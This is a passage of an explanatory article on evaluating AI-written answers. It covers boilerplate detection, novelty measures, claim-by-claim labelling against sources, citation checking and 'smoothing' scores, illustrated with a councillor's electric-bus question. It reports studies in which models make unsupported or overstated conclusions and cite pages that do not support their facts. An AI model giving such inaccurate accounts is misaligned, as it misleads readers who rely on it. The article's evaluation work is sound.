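Comparing the ideas in the answers gives a clearer picture. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model note what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 81 percent included a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people choose it.

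Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and models in *Argument Collapse*. They took 195 *New York Times* debates, each with several invited contributors, and had five models write essays on the same questions. A model judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which ones largely overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'.

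In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed. The others wrote about topics such as advertising, hand washing and religious ritual.

The size of the gap depends partly on the study's design. Editors who invite people to a debate presumably want them to disagree, and the researchers chose one representative argument per model, which hides some of the variation among that model's essays. When the researchers asked the models for a varied set of essays, between 45 and 82 percent of a model's main arguments were unique, but each model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made.

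Similar content isn't always a fault. Ten correct answers to the councillor's question should all say to order by 30 June. These comparisons are therefore most useful for open-ended requests. Even there, they show only that an idea is common, which doesn't make it wrong or irrelevant.

### The swap test

All these methods need a collection of answers. Someone with a single answer can put it under a different question of the same kind and mark every sentence that still fits. Useful content may also fit if the new question is too similar, such as one about electric buses in the next town. Even stock advice will look specific under a question that is too different, such as one about the capital of Australia.

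A suitable question for the bus answer is whether the town should replace its library computers this year. Sentences 2 and 10 fit unchanged. The advice to weigh the options carefully applies equally to computers and buses. The other eight sentences don't fit because they mention buses, the grant or the payback time.

The test misses sentences 1 and 6, although both are padding. Sentence 1 restates the question, and sentence 6 repeats a price that is specific to buses. A looser version of the test lets the reader change the name of the subject but no other facts.

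| Sentence | Deletion test | Fits the library question unchanged | Fits with the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The question is whether… | Cut | No | Yes |
| 2. Many factors matter | Cut | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Figures and payback times | Keep | No | No |
| 6. The price again | Cut | No | No |
| 9. Residents will welcome the buses | Keep | No | Yes |
| 10. Weigh the options carefully | Cut | Yes | Yes |

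The looser version catches sentences 1 and 9. Sentence 9 passes the deletion test because it contains a prediction about residents, but if the same prediction works equally well for computers, it probably isn't based on information about buses. Neither version catches sentence 6, which the deletion test easily removes.

A sentence that would fit answers to other questions may still be necessary. Advice to call an ambulance if chest pain gets worse would fit answers to many medical questions, and a patient may need it in all of them. The swap test is therefore best used to choose sentences for the deletion test. It also can't show whether a sentence specific to the question is right. A separate test, changing the sources while keeping the question fixed, shows whether the conclusion depends on the evidence.

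Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, automated a similar idea for training data. They took a small sample of questions and answers, shuffled the answers so that they no longer belonged to their questions, and trained a model on the mismatched pairs. Then they checked how well the model predicted each word of the properly matched answers:

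change in loss = loss after this training − loss before

A word's loss is higher when the model gives it a lower probability. A model trained on questions paired with the wrong answers can learn only what recurs whatever the question, so a word counts as boilerplate if its loss falls or stays the same after this training, and as specific to the case if its loss rises. In the paper's data, phrases like "Based on the user's request" counted as boilerplate.

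When Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to concentrate on the specific words, its average score on four tests of tool use and planning rose from 52.5 to 59.3. This suggests the method is useful for separating specific words from boilerplate, but they didn't design it for judging answers. It needs many answers in a similar format, and it would count a necessary warning as boilerplate if the warning appeared throughout the data.

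*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) has the narrower aim of detecting boilerplate responses, which it defines as ones that are interchangeable within their class, such as refusals, greetings and replies to thanks. Kainan and Zychlinski could tell these from ordinary answers with 97 to 99.8 percent accuracy, using the probabilities a model assigns to its first token. This can save the computation needed to generate a stock reply, but it doesn't find stock sentences inside an ordinary answer, so it would classify the whole bus answer as ordinary.

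### Templates don't prove that a machine wrote the text

Detecting a template is different from identifying who wrote a text. Shaib and colleagues do not claim that their method can detect machine writing. They found templates in nearly half of the human-written film summaries and in most of the human-written reviews of medical evidence. A model's answer may follow no recognisable template.

Structure can sometimes reveal that a model wrote a text. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) compared the introductions of 76 published linguistics articles with versions written by four models. A human reader, relying almost entirely on structure, could tell them apart in 90 percent of blind judgments. But correctly guessing who wrote an introduction doesn't establish whether it makes a good case for the research.

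Authorship does matter to anyone collecting human texts for comparison. Gueorguieva and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of their psychology graduates had used AI. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected most came from language models, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

### When a fixed form is useful

Many professions use templates on purpose. A clinical note has fixed headings so that a nurse can find a patient's allergies quickly, and a legal memo usually states the question before applying the law. A reader who knows the form spends less effort looking for things. The ratings of the empathic replies also suggest that a formula can be welcome. Gueorguieva and colleagues say they use "templated" descriptively, without passing judgment.

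A template is a fault when the answer doesn't change to suit the case. Doctors' notes can share the same headings, but if one patient's findings would fit another patient equally well, the note says little about either. Gueorguieva and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results. The models' replies referred to what each person had written, but they followed the same sequence for workplace disputes and mental illness, which suggests some insensitivity to context.

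Experienced writers adapt even a conventional form. In the standard account, a research introduction has three moves: it establishes the field, points out a gap, and presents the study as filling it. Sadallah and colleagues found that the published introductions used 2.67 of these moves on average, while the models nearly always used all three. The most common sequence of three smaller steps appeared in 25 percent of the published introductions, while each model's most common sequence appeared in 33 to 57 percent of its own.

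The researchers then gave the models definitions of the moves and told them that the moves could recur and come in any order. The introductions became more rigid. Almost every one had all three moves, and all four models returned to an earlier move less often than before. Describing a good form to a model may therefore make it follow the form more closely without helping it decide when to depart from that form.

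To check whether a model fits the form of its answer to the request, an evaluator can give it two requests that call for different treatment. One person might ask how to tell an employer about an illness, and another might say that they only want someone to listen. A list of tips would suit the first person but ignore what the second asked for. If both get the list, the evaluator has found a fault that they could not have seen from either reply alone.

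## Finding what an answer adds to its sources

An answer can be concise, free of templates and well suited to the request, and still contain only what its sources already state. For example, the manager who asked for a choice of supplier got three accurate summaries. To detect this fault, a reader has to compare the answer with its sources claim by claim. The reader first has to decide what counts as adding something, because in one well-established sense an answer can't add anything.

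### How a conclusion can be informative

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be the sources and Y the fact that the reader wants to know. If a model computes its answer, t(X), from the sources alone, then:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

By this rule, the *data processing inequality*, summarising, comparing or calculating cannot make the answer carry more information about the world than the sources do. In the bus example, the three sources together already imply that the town would recover its money in six years with the grant.

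On a common account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out nothing that the premises don't, so on this account it contains no new information. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's objection that deduction must give us new information in some sense, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

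The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that a theorem may be "psychologically new" because we hadn't noticed that the premises contained it. Hintikka wanted a less subjective account, so he distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it can increase. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this distinction helps with only some deductions, and with none in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

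They propose grading deductions by how much temporary supposition they require. Suppose a key is either at the depot or at the office, and both open at nine. To conclude that someone can fetch the key at nine, we have to suppose that it is at the depot, then suppose that it is at the office, and see that the result is the same. Neither supposition is among the premises. On this account, a deduction that needs no suppositions is uninformative, and one that needs many nested suppositions is deep. Answering the councillor's question also requires some supposition, because someone has to work out what happens if the town meets the deadline and if it doesn't.

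Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make information depend on what a particular reader can work out. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any of these methods can achieve without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. *Usable information* is the difference:

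I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The main example is an intercepted message in code. The coded and decoded versions have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. For an ordinary reader, the usable information in the coded version is close to zero, and decoding raises it. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information. The inequality holds again if V includes every possible method, because the measure is then Shannon mutual information.

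A conditional version measures what one text adds to another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it as the information in Z about Y that is usable beyond W. If W is the sources and Z is the answer:

what the answer adds = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z)

Suppose a councillor has read the three bus sources but done no arithmetic, and thinks the buses are as likely as not to pay for themselves without the grant. That is one bit of uncertainty, so if sentence 8 removes it, the answer has added one bit. An accountant who had already divided $300,000 by $25,000 would learn nothing from the same sentence.

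Nobody can list all the methods available to a real reader, so this is more useful as a definition than as a measurement. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating everything a reader couldn't predict as valuable. They trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. Each automaton ran for the same number of steps. One rule produced a repetitive pattern that the model learned almost at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the model learned nothing from it. A third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the model kept learning from them.

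Finzi and colleagues call this learnable structure *epiplexity*. Processing can create it, but the same amount of processing can produce only noise. They also point out that epiplexity doesn't measure the structure's relevance to a particular task.

### Four baselines for novelty

"New" also needs a baseline. Four are useful for judging answers, and a claim can be new by one and old by another.

| Baseline | A claim is new if… | Example |
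|---|---|---|
| One source | That source doesn't contain it | The grant, compared with Source 1 |
| All the sources together | None of them states it | The six-year payback |
| The model's memory | The model couldn't have written it without the sources | The grant's deadline |
| The reader | The reader didn't know it and wouldn't have worked it out | The price difference, for the councillor |

The second baseline matters most for synthesis. The fourth baseline determines whether a sentence is filler, which is why sentences 3, 4 and 5 stayed in after the deletion test even though they only restate the sources.

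A claim can also go beyond the sources by drawing on outside knowledge. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) examined this in peer reviews of scientific papers and found that 83.1 percent of the insights from AI needed only the submitted paper and generic knowledge of reviewing, compared with 39.9 percent of those from people. Human reviewers more often added something that wasn't in the paper. But human involvement changed where the insights came from more clearly than it changed their overall quality, so outside knowledge isn't automatically an improvement. A claim based on outside knowledge also needs its own source if the answer is supposed to rest on its sources.

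### Testing one claim at a time

The first step is to split the answer into claims. The human evaluators for *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert research reports, extracted the core claims from each sentence, separated claims that shared a sentence, and replaced pronouns with what they referred to. They also sorted the claims into six categories by where their support came from. One category was for recaps, which keeps a repeated claim from counting as a new one, and another was for claims with no known source. Two reports produced 728 claims, so it is sensible to check a sample of a long report.

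Next, the evaluator checks each claim against each source separately to identify the restated claims. The evaluator then checks whether each remaining claim follows from the sources taken together, which separates derived claims from unsupported ones.

When applying the single-source test, an evaluator has to distinguish what a source states from what follows from it. Source 2 gives a saving of $25,000 a year over 12 years but never gives the total. The claim that an electric bus saves $300,000 over its life is therefore derived, although from only one source. An evaluator might label it restated because an automatic checker would probably report that Source 2 supports the total.

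*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) automates a similar pair of tests by asking a model whether the sources together support a fact and whether each source does on its own. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100 against human annotations, so a person should review any label that matters.

The joint test also needs a rule against filling gaps in the evidence. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, lets model judges combine several pieces of evidence to support a claim but forbids them to supply missing premises. If a source supports only one part of a claim, the judge must call the support partial. Under these rules, sentence 9 of the bus answer, which predicts that residents will welcome the new buses, is unsupported. A judge could easily reason that electric buses are quiet and people like quiet streets, but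 no source mentions noise or residents' opinions.

To confirm that a claim combines sources, the evaluator can leave them out one at a time. Calculating the six-year payback requires the price from Source 1, the annual saving from Source 2 and the grant from Source 3, so it is impossible if any one of them is missing.

The last task is to count the steps of reasoning behind each sentence. Sentence 7 takes two: subtracting the grant from the extra cost, which leaves $150,000, and dividing that by $25,000. Sentence 8 takes about three: dividing $300,000 by $25,000 to get 12 years, comparing that with the life of the bus, and connecting the result to the grant deadline. The count depends on how finely someone divides the reasoning, so it is useful only for comparing answers counted under the same rules. A long chain of reasoning can also end in a conclusion stronger than the evidence allows,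 which requires a separate check.

### Asking the model to label its own claims

Having the model label each claim as it writes would save work. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They gave each of three tools (NotebookLM, Codex and Claude Code) the same 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, and asked for a synthesis on ten themes. The tools had to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles.

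Two experts scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written them. Both rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. One expert gave 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and described the outputs as "just a summary without any insights". The other, who had led a published review of the same articles, was more generous and gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight. Claude Code had cited 79 of the articles, but the first expert's insight score suggests that wide citation alone didn't impress that expert.

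Both experts found the labels unclear, and the prompt had never defined an inference across articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues also blame their prompt for some of the lack of insight. Its rules penalised unsupported statements but didn't reward justified inferences, so it was safest to report only what the articles contained. An evaluator who wants such labels should define each one with an example and check the labels independently.

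The researchers got better results when they had each tool fill in a table with a row for each article, including a quotation and its page number. A script then searched the articles for the quotations. All of Codex's and Claude Code's quotations were word for word, as were 94 of NotebookLM's 101. A table like this makes the single-source test much faster.

It doesn't replace reading. The tools misclassified between 40 and 79 percent of passing mentions of the plume as substantial discussions. A restated claim can also repeat a source's mistake. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

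### Why word overlap can't measure novelty

Counting shared words is cheaper than reading, and researchers who study summaries have several standard measures for it. They look for copied fragments, which are runs of one or more words that also occur in the source:

- coverage = words in copied fragments / words in the summary
- density = sum of the squared lengths of the fragments / words in the summary
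- new word pairs = neighbouring pairs that don't occur in the source / all neighbouring pairs

Density is higher when the copied fragments are long because their lengths are squared. The table shows these measures for four sentences of the bus answer, compared with all three sources. The last row is an extra sentence that reverses the claim in Source 1.

| Sentence | Label | Coverage | Density | New word pairs |
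|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The price | Restated | 67% | 2.8 | 45% |
| 6. The price again | Restated | 26% | 0.3 | 100% |
| 7. Recovery in six years | Derived | 13% | 0.1 | 100% |
| 9. Residents will welcome the buses | Unsupported | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| "A diesel bus costs $300,000 more than an electric bus" | Unsupported, and false | 100% | 3.4 | 11% |

The repeated fact, the real conclusion and the invention all contain only new word pairs. Coverage makes the invention look the most original of the three. The false sentence looks the most faithful to the sources because it uses exactly the words of Source 1 in a different order. Comparing longer word sequences or using a larger sample wouldn't fix this, because whether a claim follows from the sources depends on its meaning.

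Models also change the style of what they paraphrase, which makes restatement look newer. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan studied Reddit Answers, a search feature that combines users' comments into a single reply, in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026). Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the comments it quoted and 0.06 percent of its replies. Such a change can produce many new word sequences without any new inference. It can also remove information, since advice means something different when the reader knows it comes from one person's experience.

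Overlap can still save some work. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of data for training models on long documents, treats a sentence as a paraphrase of its evidence if the evidence contains more than 85 percent of the sentence's content words. It leaves the other cases to a model, because a paraphrase of an earlier sentence often uses different words and looks just like a new inference. The 85 percent rule would count the false sentence about diesel buses as a paraphrase, so it needs a separate check that the evidence supports the sentence.

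### Separating memory from reading

A claim in an answer may come from the model's training rather than from the sources it cites, and a list of citations doesn't show which. When Goyal and colleagues gave two models 1,000 advice questions with optional web search, GPT-4o-mini used search on 3.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on 20.0 percent. These models are no longer recent, but evaluators still need to check whether a system retrieved anything at all.

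To estimate what reading the sources contributed, the evaluator can ask the model the same question without sources and with search turned off. It is better to do this several times because the answers vary. The evaluator then marks which claims in the original answer also appear in the new ones.

For the bus question, a model without sources would probably write that electric buses cost more to buy and less to run, and that many factors matter. It might well predict that residents will be pleased. The size and deadline of an invented grant couldn't be in its training data, so sentences 5, 7 and 8 depend on the sources.

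If the model also makes a claim when it answers without the sources, the claim can't be evidence of careful reading. Even a claim it makes only with the sources may have come from memory, since a model doesn't write down everything it knows. A claim from memory may still be true and useful, in which case the evaluator should find a source for it and credit the answer for the fact but not for synthesis.

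Saving the retrieved documents with the answer is important because an evaluator who repeats the search later may be checking the answer against sources the model never saw. Goyal and colleagues sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each and found that most of the differences between runs arose because the system had retrieved different posts. They also tried two automatic methods of checking whether the quoted comments supported the claims in the replies. Both methods found unsupported claims, but at such different rates that the researchers didn't treat either rate as precise.

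### Insight rates in financial reports

In *AnalysisBank*, Yang and colleagues turned claim labels into a score. They had four models write reports from 460 sets of market data and 132 transcripts of company earnings calls. A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, removed the executive summaries and investment recommendations, split the rest into claims and gave each claim one of four labels:

- **Factual:** it restates a number or fact from the source.
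- **Standard:** a competent analyst would routinely make this point from the data.
- **Novel:** it combines conditions, attributes a cause or projects a consequence in a way that the source doesn't state.
- **Generic:** it would fit any report of the same type.

Two rates follow from the counts:

insight rate = novel / (novel + standard + generic + factual)

analysis rate = (novel + standard) / (novel + standard + generic + factual)

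The judge also counted the steps behind each claim, with a plain fact counting as one. When the models received only a prompt and the data, their reports averaged 1.8 to 2.2 steps per claim. Between 28 and 55 percent of the claims were analysis of some kind. The table shows the insight rates, in percent. The "library" columns are for reports written with a collection of expert methods. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the judge rated the plain-prompt report at least as good as a published analyst's report.

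| Model | Market data, plain prompt | Market data, library | Earnings calls, plain prompt | Earnings calls, library | Earnings calls, plain prompt: won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 22.5 | 6.6 | 18.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 26.1 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.5 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 18.1 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.8 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 100.0 |

With a plain prompt, only about 4 to 16 percent of the claims were novel. Qwen3.5-9B's reports on earnings calls had an insight rate of 3.7 percent, yet they won or tied against the analysts' reports 95.0 percent of the time. GPT-5.1's insight rate was four times as high, but its rate of wins and ties was only five percentage points higher. A high rate of wins and ties is therefore very poor evidence that a report contains any insight.

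The judge may have had good reasons for its preferences. In Qwen3.5-9B's reports, 98.5 percent of the figures it could check were correct, and an investor who missed the call might want an accurate account of it. But length and polish could also explain those preferences. Two human annotators, by contrast, ranked 30 sets of reports by insight alone, and on earnings calls they preferred the library version in at least 96.7 percent of the paired comparisons.

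### What the library of expert methods contributed

To build the library, Yang and colleagues had a model extract the inferences analysts made in 550 expert reports for each kind of data. Each entry pairs a pattern in the data with an *analytical move*, an instruction for what to do when that pattern occurs. In the pattern drawn from the first section's JPMorgan example, revenue falls sharply, but by less than expected and less than a competitor's. The move is to compare the fall with both benchmarks and consider whether the company has gained market share.

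For a new report, the system finds notable patterns in the data and retrieves five matching entries from the library. The model carries out each entry's move separately, then writes the report from the results. With the library, the insight rate was 1.7 to 3.7 times that of the best alternative in seven of the eight combinations of model and data. The exception was GPT-5.1 on earnings calls, where the rate barely changed.

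Two of the alternatives used the same expert reports but retrieved a plan for the whole report instead of individual moves. Neither got above 14.0 percent, which fits Yang and colleagues' criticism of systems that prescribe only a report's sections.

Carrying out the moves before writing also helped. On earnings calls, Qwen3.5-9B had an insight rate of 23.8 percent with the full system and 19.2 percent when it received the moves but went straight to writing. The rate was 11 to 13 percent when the writing step received only the transcript or a list of the patterns in it.

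Yang and colleagues examined the 30 cases where the library had helped most. For 42 percent of the novel claims they traced to the library, the plain-prompt report had cited the same data without drawing the inference, so more searching wouldn't have helped. For the rest, it had left out the pattern or mentioned it only in general terms.

### Novel claims aren't always derived claims

A claim's support needs checking before its novelty, as one of the system's novel claims shows. A company's operating cash flow had grown 34 percent to $347 million, which was 31.5 percent of a larger competitor's $1.1 billion. In its report, the system concluded that the company was less efficient at generating cash, but a smaller company can generate less cash and be just as efficient. The retrieved move included an instruction to relate each company's cash flow to its overall value. That would have accounted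 for the difference in size, but the quoted conclusion doesn't make this comparison.

Yang and colleagues also had a person check a sample of claims against the source. In the reports by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source contradicted 3 of 32 novel claims and the annotator couldn't verify 69 percent, which leaves only 7 that the source supported. In those by Qwen3-8B, the source contradicted 8 of 28 and the annotator couldn't verify 61 percent, which leaves only 3.

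The samples are small, and "unverifiable" is a strict label for a cautious inference. For example, figures from two banks can make it likely that one has gained market share without confirming it. Still, a derived claim has to follow from the sources, and most of these novel claims didn't clearly do so. The published insight rates are therefore best read as the share of claims that attempt an insight.

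Conclusions that the judge counts as novel could also come from the model's training data. One of the transcripts is from the first quarter of 2022, and analysts commented on such results at the time. A model trained on their commentary could repeat their conclusions, and the judge would count these as novel because they aren't in the transcript. Running the model without the transcript would help to identify such cases.

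People don't agree closely about what is novel, either. Two annotators labelled 277 claims without seeing the judge's labels. Across all four labels, their kappa was 0.50, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.41 and 0.47. But on whether a claim was novel, the annotators' kappa fell to 0.25. Rates for whole reports were steadier, with a correlation of 0.64 between the human and model judge's insight rates. Yang and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare reports and don't rely on the label of any single claim.

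Ratings of how good an insight is can be even less consistent. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that reads records of AI agents at work and reports why they fail. Twelve experts scored 23 findings from this system and a rival. Their agreement was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two systems' average scores were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Yet practitioners who used the first system's reports improved their agents' results by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for those who used the rival's. Experts who read findings one at a time may not be able to tell which will be useful.

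### Mapping evidence to conclusions

Labels treat each claim separately, but a conclusion often depends on an earlier one. In LongForge, Chen and colleagues represent these connections as a graph. Each point in the graph is either a passage quoted exactly from the document or a sentence of the answer. A reasoning step links one or more passages or earlier sentences to the sentence they are supposed to support. A sentence that no step leads to is *isolated*, which means the answer states it without any basis in the document.

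A language model draws the links and judges whether each step holds, and a program calculates four measures:

- **Breadth:** the number of different passages that the answer uses.
- **Depth:** the longest chain of steps from a passage to a sentence that directly answers the question.
- **Correctness:** the share of steps whose inputs support their conclusion.
- **Completeness:** the share of the things the question asks for that a non-isolated sentence answers.

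Before measuring depth, the program merges every paraphrase with the passage or sentence it paraphrases, so that an answer can't gain depth by repeating itself. In 486 of the 6,834 training examples that Chen and colleagues analysed, this merging reduced a chain of three or more steps to a single step.

In 43.4 percent of the examples, which came from seven datasets, the answer had a depth of 1, with no intermediate reasoning written down. The inputs didn't support 23.3 percent of all steps. Breadth and depth were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so an answer that draws on many passages is hardly more likely to contain reasoning based on them. Longer chains also tended to have a lower share of valid steps, so Chen and colleagues report the four measures separately. A combined score would make long but faulty reasoning look good.

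These figures describe training data, and answers to real users may differ. The graph seems fairly reliable. Two people checked 346 of the examples, and the stricter one found the measures of breadth, depth and completeness acceptable in more than 97 percent and correctness in 90 percent. However, the method took about 100 model calls per example, because the model reads every part of the document to find evidence.

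Depth measures only the reasoning written out in an answer. A model might state a difficult conclusion in one sentence and leave out the working. Its answer would count as shallow, although an expert reader might prefer it. The measure is more useful for finding answers that only appear to contain reasoning than for ranking good ones.

### Labelling the bus answer

In the bus answer, sentence 1 restates the question and makes no claim. Sentence 6 repeats the price from sentence 3, so the price counts once.

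| Sentence | Sources needed | Relation to the sources | *AnalysisBank* label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Many factors matter | – | – | Generic |
| 3. $300,000 more to buy | 1 | Restated | Factual |
| 4. Saves $25,000 a year | 2 | Restated | Factual |
| 5. Grant of $150,000 | 3 | Restated | Factual |
| 7. Recovery in six years | 1, 2 and 3 | Derived | Standard |
| 8. Pays only if ordered by 30 June | 1, 2 and 3 | Derived | Novel |
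| 9. Residents will welcome the buses | None supports it | Unsupported | Set aside |
| 10. Weigh the options carefully | – | – | Generic |

The answer contains two generic sentences, three restated claims, two derived claims and one unsupported claim. Sentence 7 is standard because anyone assessing a purchase would calculate the payback time. Sentence 8 is novel because it compares the outcome with and without the grant and shows why the deadline is a reason to act.

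Setting aside sentence 9 leaves seven claims. The insight rate is 1/7, or 14 percent, and the analysis rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. Cutting the two generic sentences would raise these to 1/5 and 2/5 without giving the councillor anything new. Adding five accurate facts from longer sources would lower the insight rate to 1/12, even if the councillor needed every one of them. The number of insights should therefore appear alongside the rate.

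The rate also depends heavily on single labels. An evaluator who considered sentence 8 routine would get an insight rate of zero. One who skipped the test for support might see sentence 9 as a projected consequence and call it novel, so a made-up claim would raise the rate to 2/8, or 25 percent.

A LongForge graph has a similar limitation. Source passages support every step in the answer, so its correctness score is perfect. Sentence 9 doesn't lower the score, because no step leads to it. It appears only in the list of isolated sentences, along with the restated question and the stock advice in sentences 2 and 10. Sentence 8 is also a single step in the graph, although it contains two inferences: that recovery takes the whole life of the bus, and that the town therefore has to order by 30 June. Splitting the sentence before drawing the graph would let a reader check each inference separately.

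## Checking that the conclusions follow from the evidence

An evaluator who has labelled a claim as new still has to check the reasoning behind it. Pure inventions are fairly easy to find because nothing in the sources resembles them. Conclusions that go slightly too far are harder. Suppose the bus answer had contained this sentence:

*Electric buses pay for themselves in six years.*

The arithmetic is right only for orders that qualify for the grant. Without the grant, recovery takes twelve years, so the sentence is an example of smoothing. A councillor who relied on it might delay the order until July and lose $150,000 per bus.

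### Why a working citation isn't enough

The usual check is to open the source cited for a claim and see whether it supports the claim, and many citations fail it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write cited reports. A program tested whether each link opened. Model judges then decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the specific facts.

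For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39 to 77 percent of the time. So a reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right topic has learned little about whether the claims are accurate.

The share of claims supported by their cited pages also fell as the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the cited page supported 79 percent of its claims. With 150 calls, that fell to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The design of the check may also contribute, because the judge compares a claim with one page at a time and fails it if the facts aren't on that page. A claim that correctly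 combines figures from two pages could fail on both. Some of the failed claims may therefore be synthesis, and a model that has read more pages has more opportunity to attempt it.

A check can also be too lenient. Many automatic fact-checkers pool the documents and accept a claim if any one of them supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each claim as supported, contradicted or irrelevant against every document. In its worked example, an answer makes six claims and at least one document supports each, so a pooled check would give the answer a perfect score even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

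Asking a model for a balanced answer doesn't help much. On 100 questions with conflicting sources, the sources both supported and contradicted 51 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims, and two prompts that asked for balance lowered this only to 50 percent. With Qwen3-32B, the more strongly worded prompt raised it from 54 to 56 percent.

Even these labels would miss the problem with the bus sentence, because none of the three sources alone supports or contradicts a payback time of six years. The conflict appears only when someone combines them. Singha Roy and colleagues similarly object that a claim may leave out an important condition even when every cited document supports it.

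### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues designed SmoothScore to compare each conclusion with all the documents that a report cites. It has five steps:

1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It keeps the report's wording, including any hedges and conditions nearby, because dropping "in small trials" would create smoothing that wasn't in the report.
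2. Two agents read every cited document, including those cited for other claims. One collects evidence that supports the conclusion. The other collects evidence that contradicts or limits it, and notes where rival approaches have succeeded. Both have to quote the documents exactly.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or reliability, and merges duplicates.
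4. A model files each quotation under the aspect it is about, whether it helps or hurts the conclusion. This puts evidence on the same point side by side.
5. A judge reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

GPT-5-mini does the first four steps, and GPT-5 is the judge. The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. The table illustrates this with invented claims about the buses.

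| Score | Smallest change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | If the town orders by 30 June, it recovers the extra cost of each bus in six years |
| 2 | Add a caveat | With the grant, the town recovers the extra cost of each bus in six years |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or certainty | Electric buses pay for themselves in six years |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion | Electric buses save the town money whenever it buys them |
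| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The town will save more if it orders after 30 June |

The claim that scores 2 leaves out the deadline, but the councillor at least knows that the figure depends on a grant. This claim is sentence 7 of the original answer, where it would need no change because sentences 5 and 8 give the deadline.

The judge has to consider how strongly the claim is worded. One sound counterexample is enough to refute "this always works", but even a few wouldn't refute "this can work". The judge also must not decide by counting quotations. One conclusion was that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 quotations that supported it and 77 that contradicted or limited it, yet the conclusion scored 2. Most of the objections showed where the method works badly, which doesn't prevent it from becoming mainstream.

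### How much smoothing there is

Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 conclusions from seven systems' answers to 125 questions. The questions came from four sets, and all required drawing on several documents. Each range in the table shows a system's lowest and highest results across the four sets. The last column covers only ResearcherBench, the largest set, which has 65 questions about AI research.

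| System | Mean score | Claims at 3 or above | Claims at 4 or 5 | Cited links opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% | Under 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
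| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 23–35% | Unknown |

Even for the best systems, about a quarter of the main conclusions needed an important change. Scores of 5 were rare, which fits the idea that smoothed claims usually have some support.

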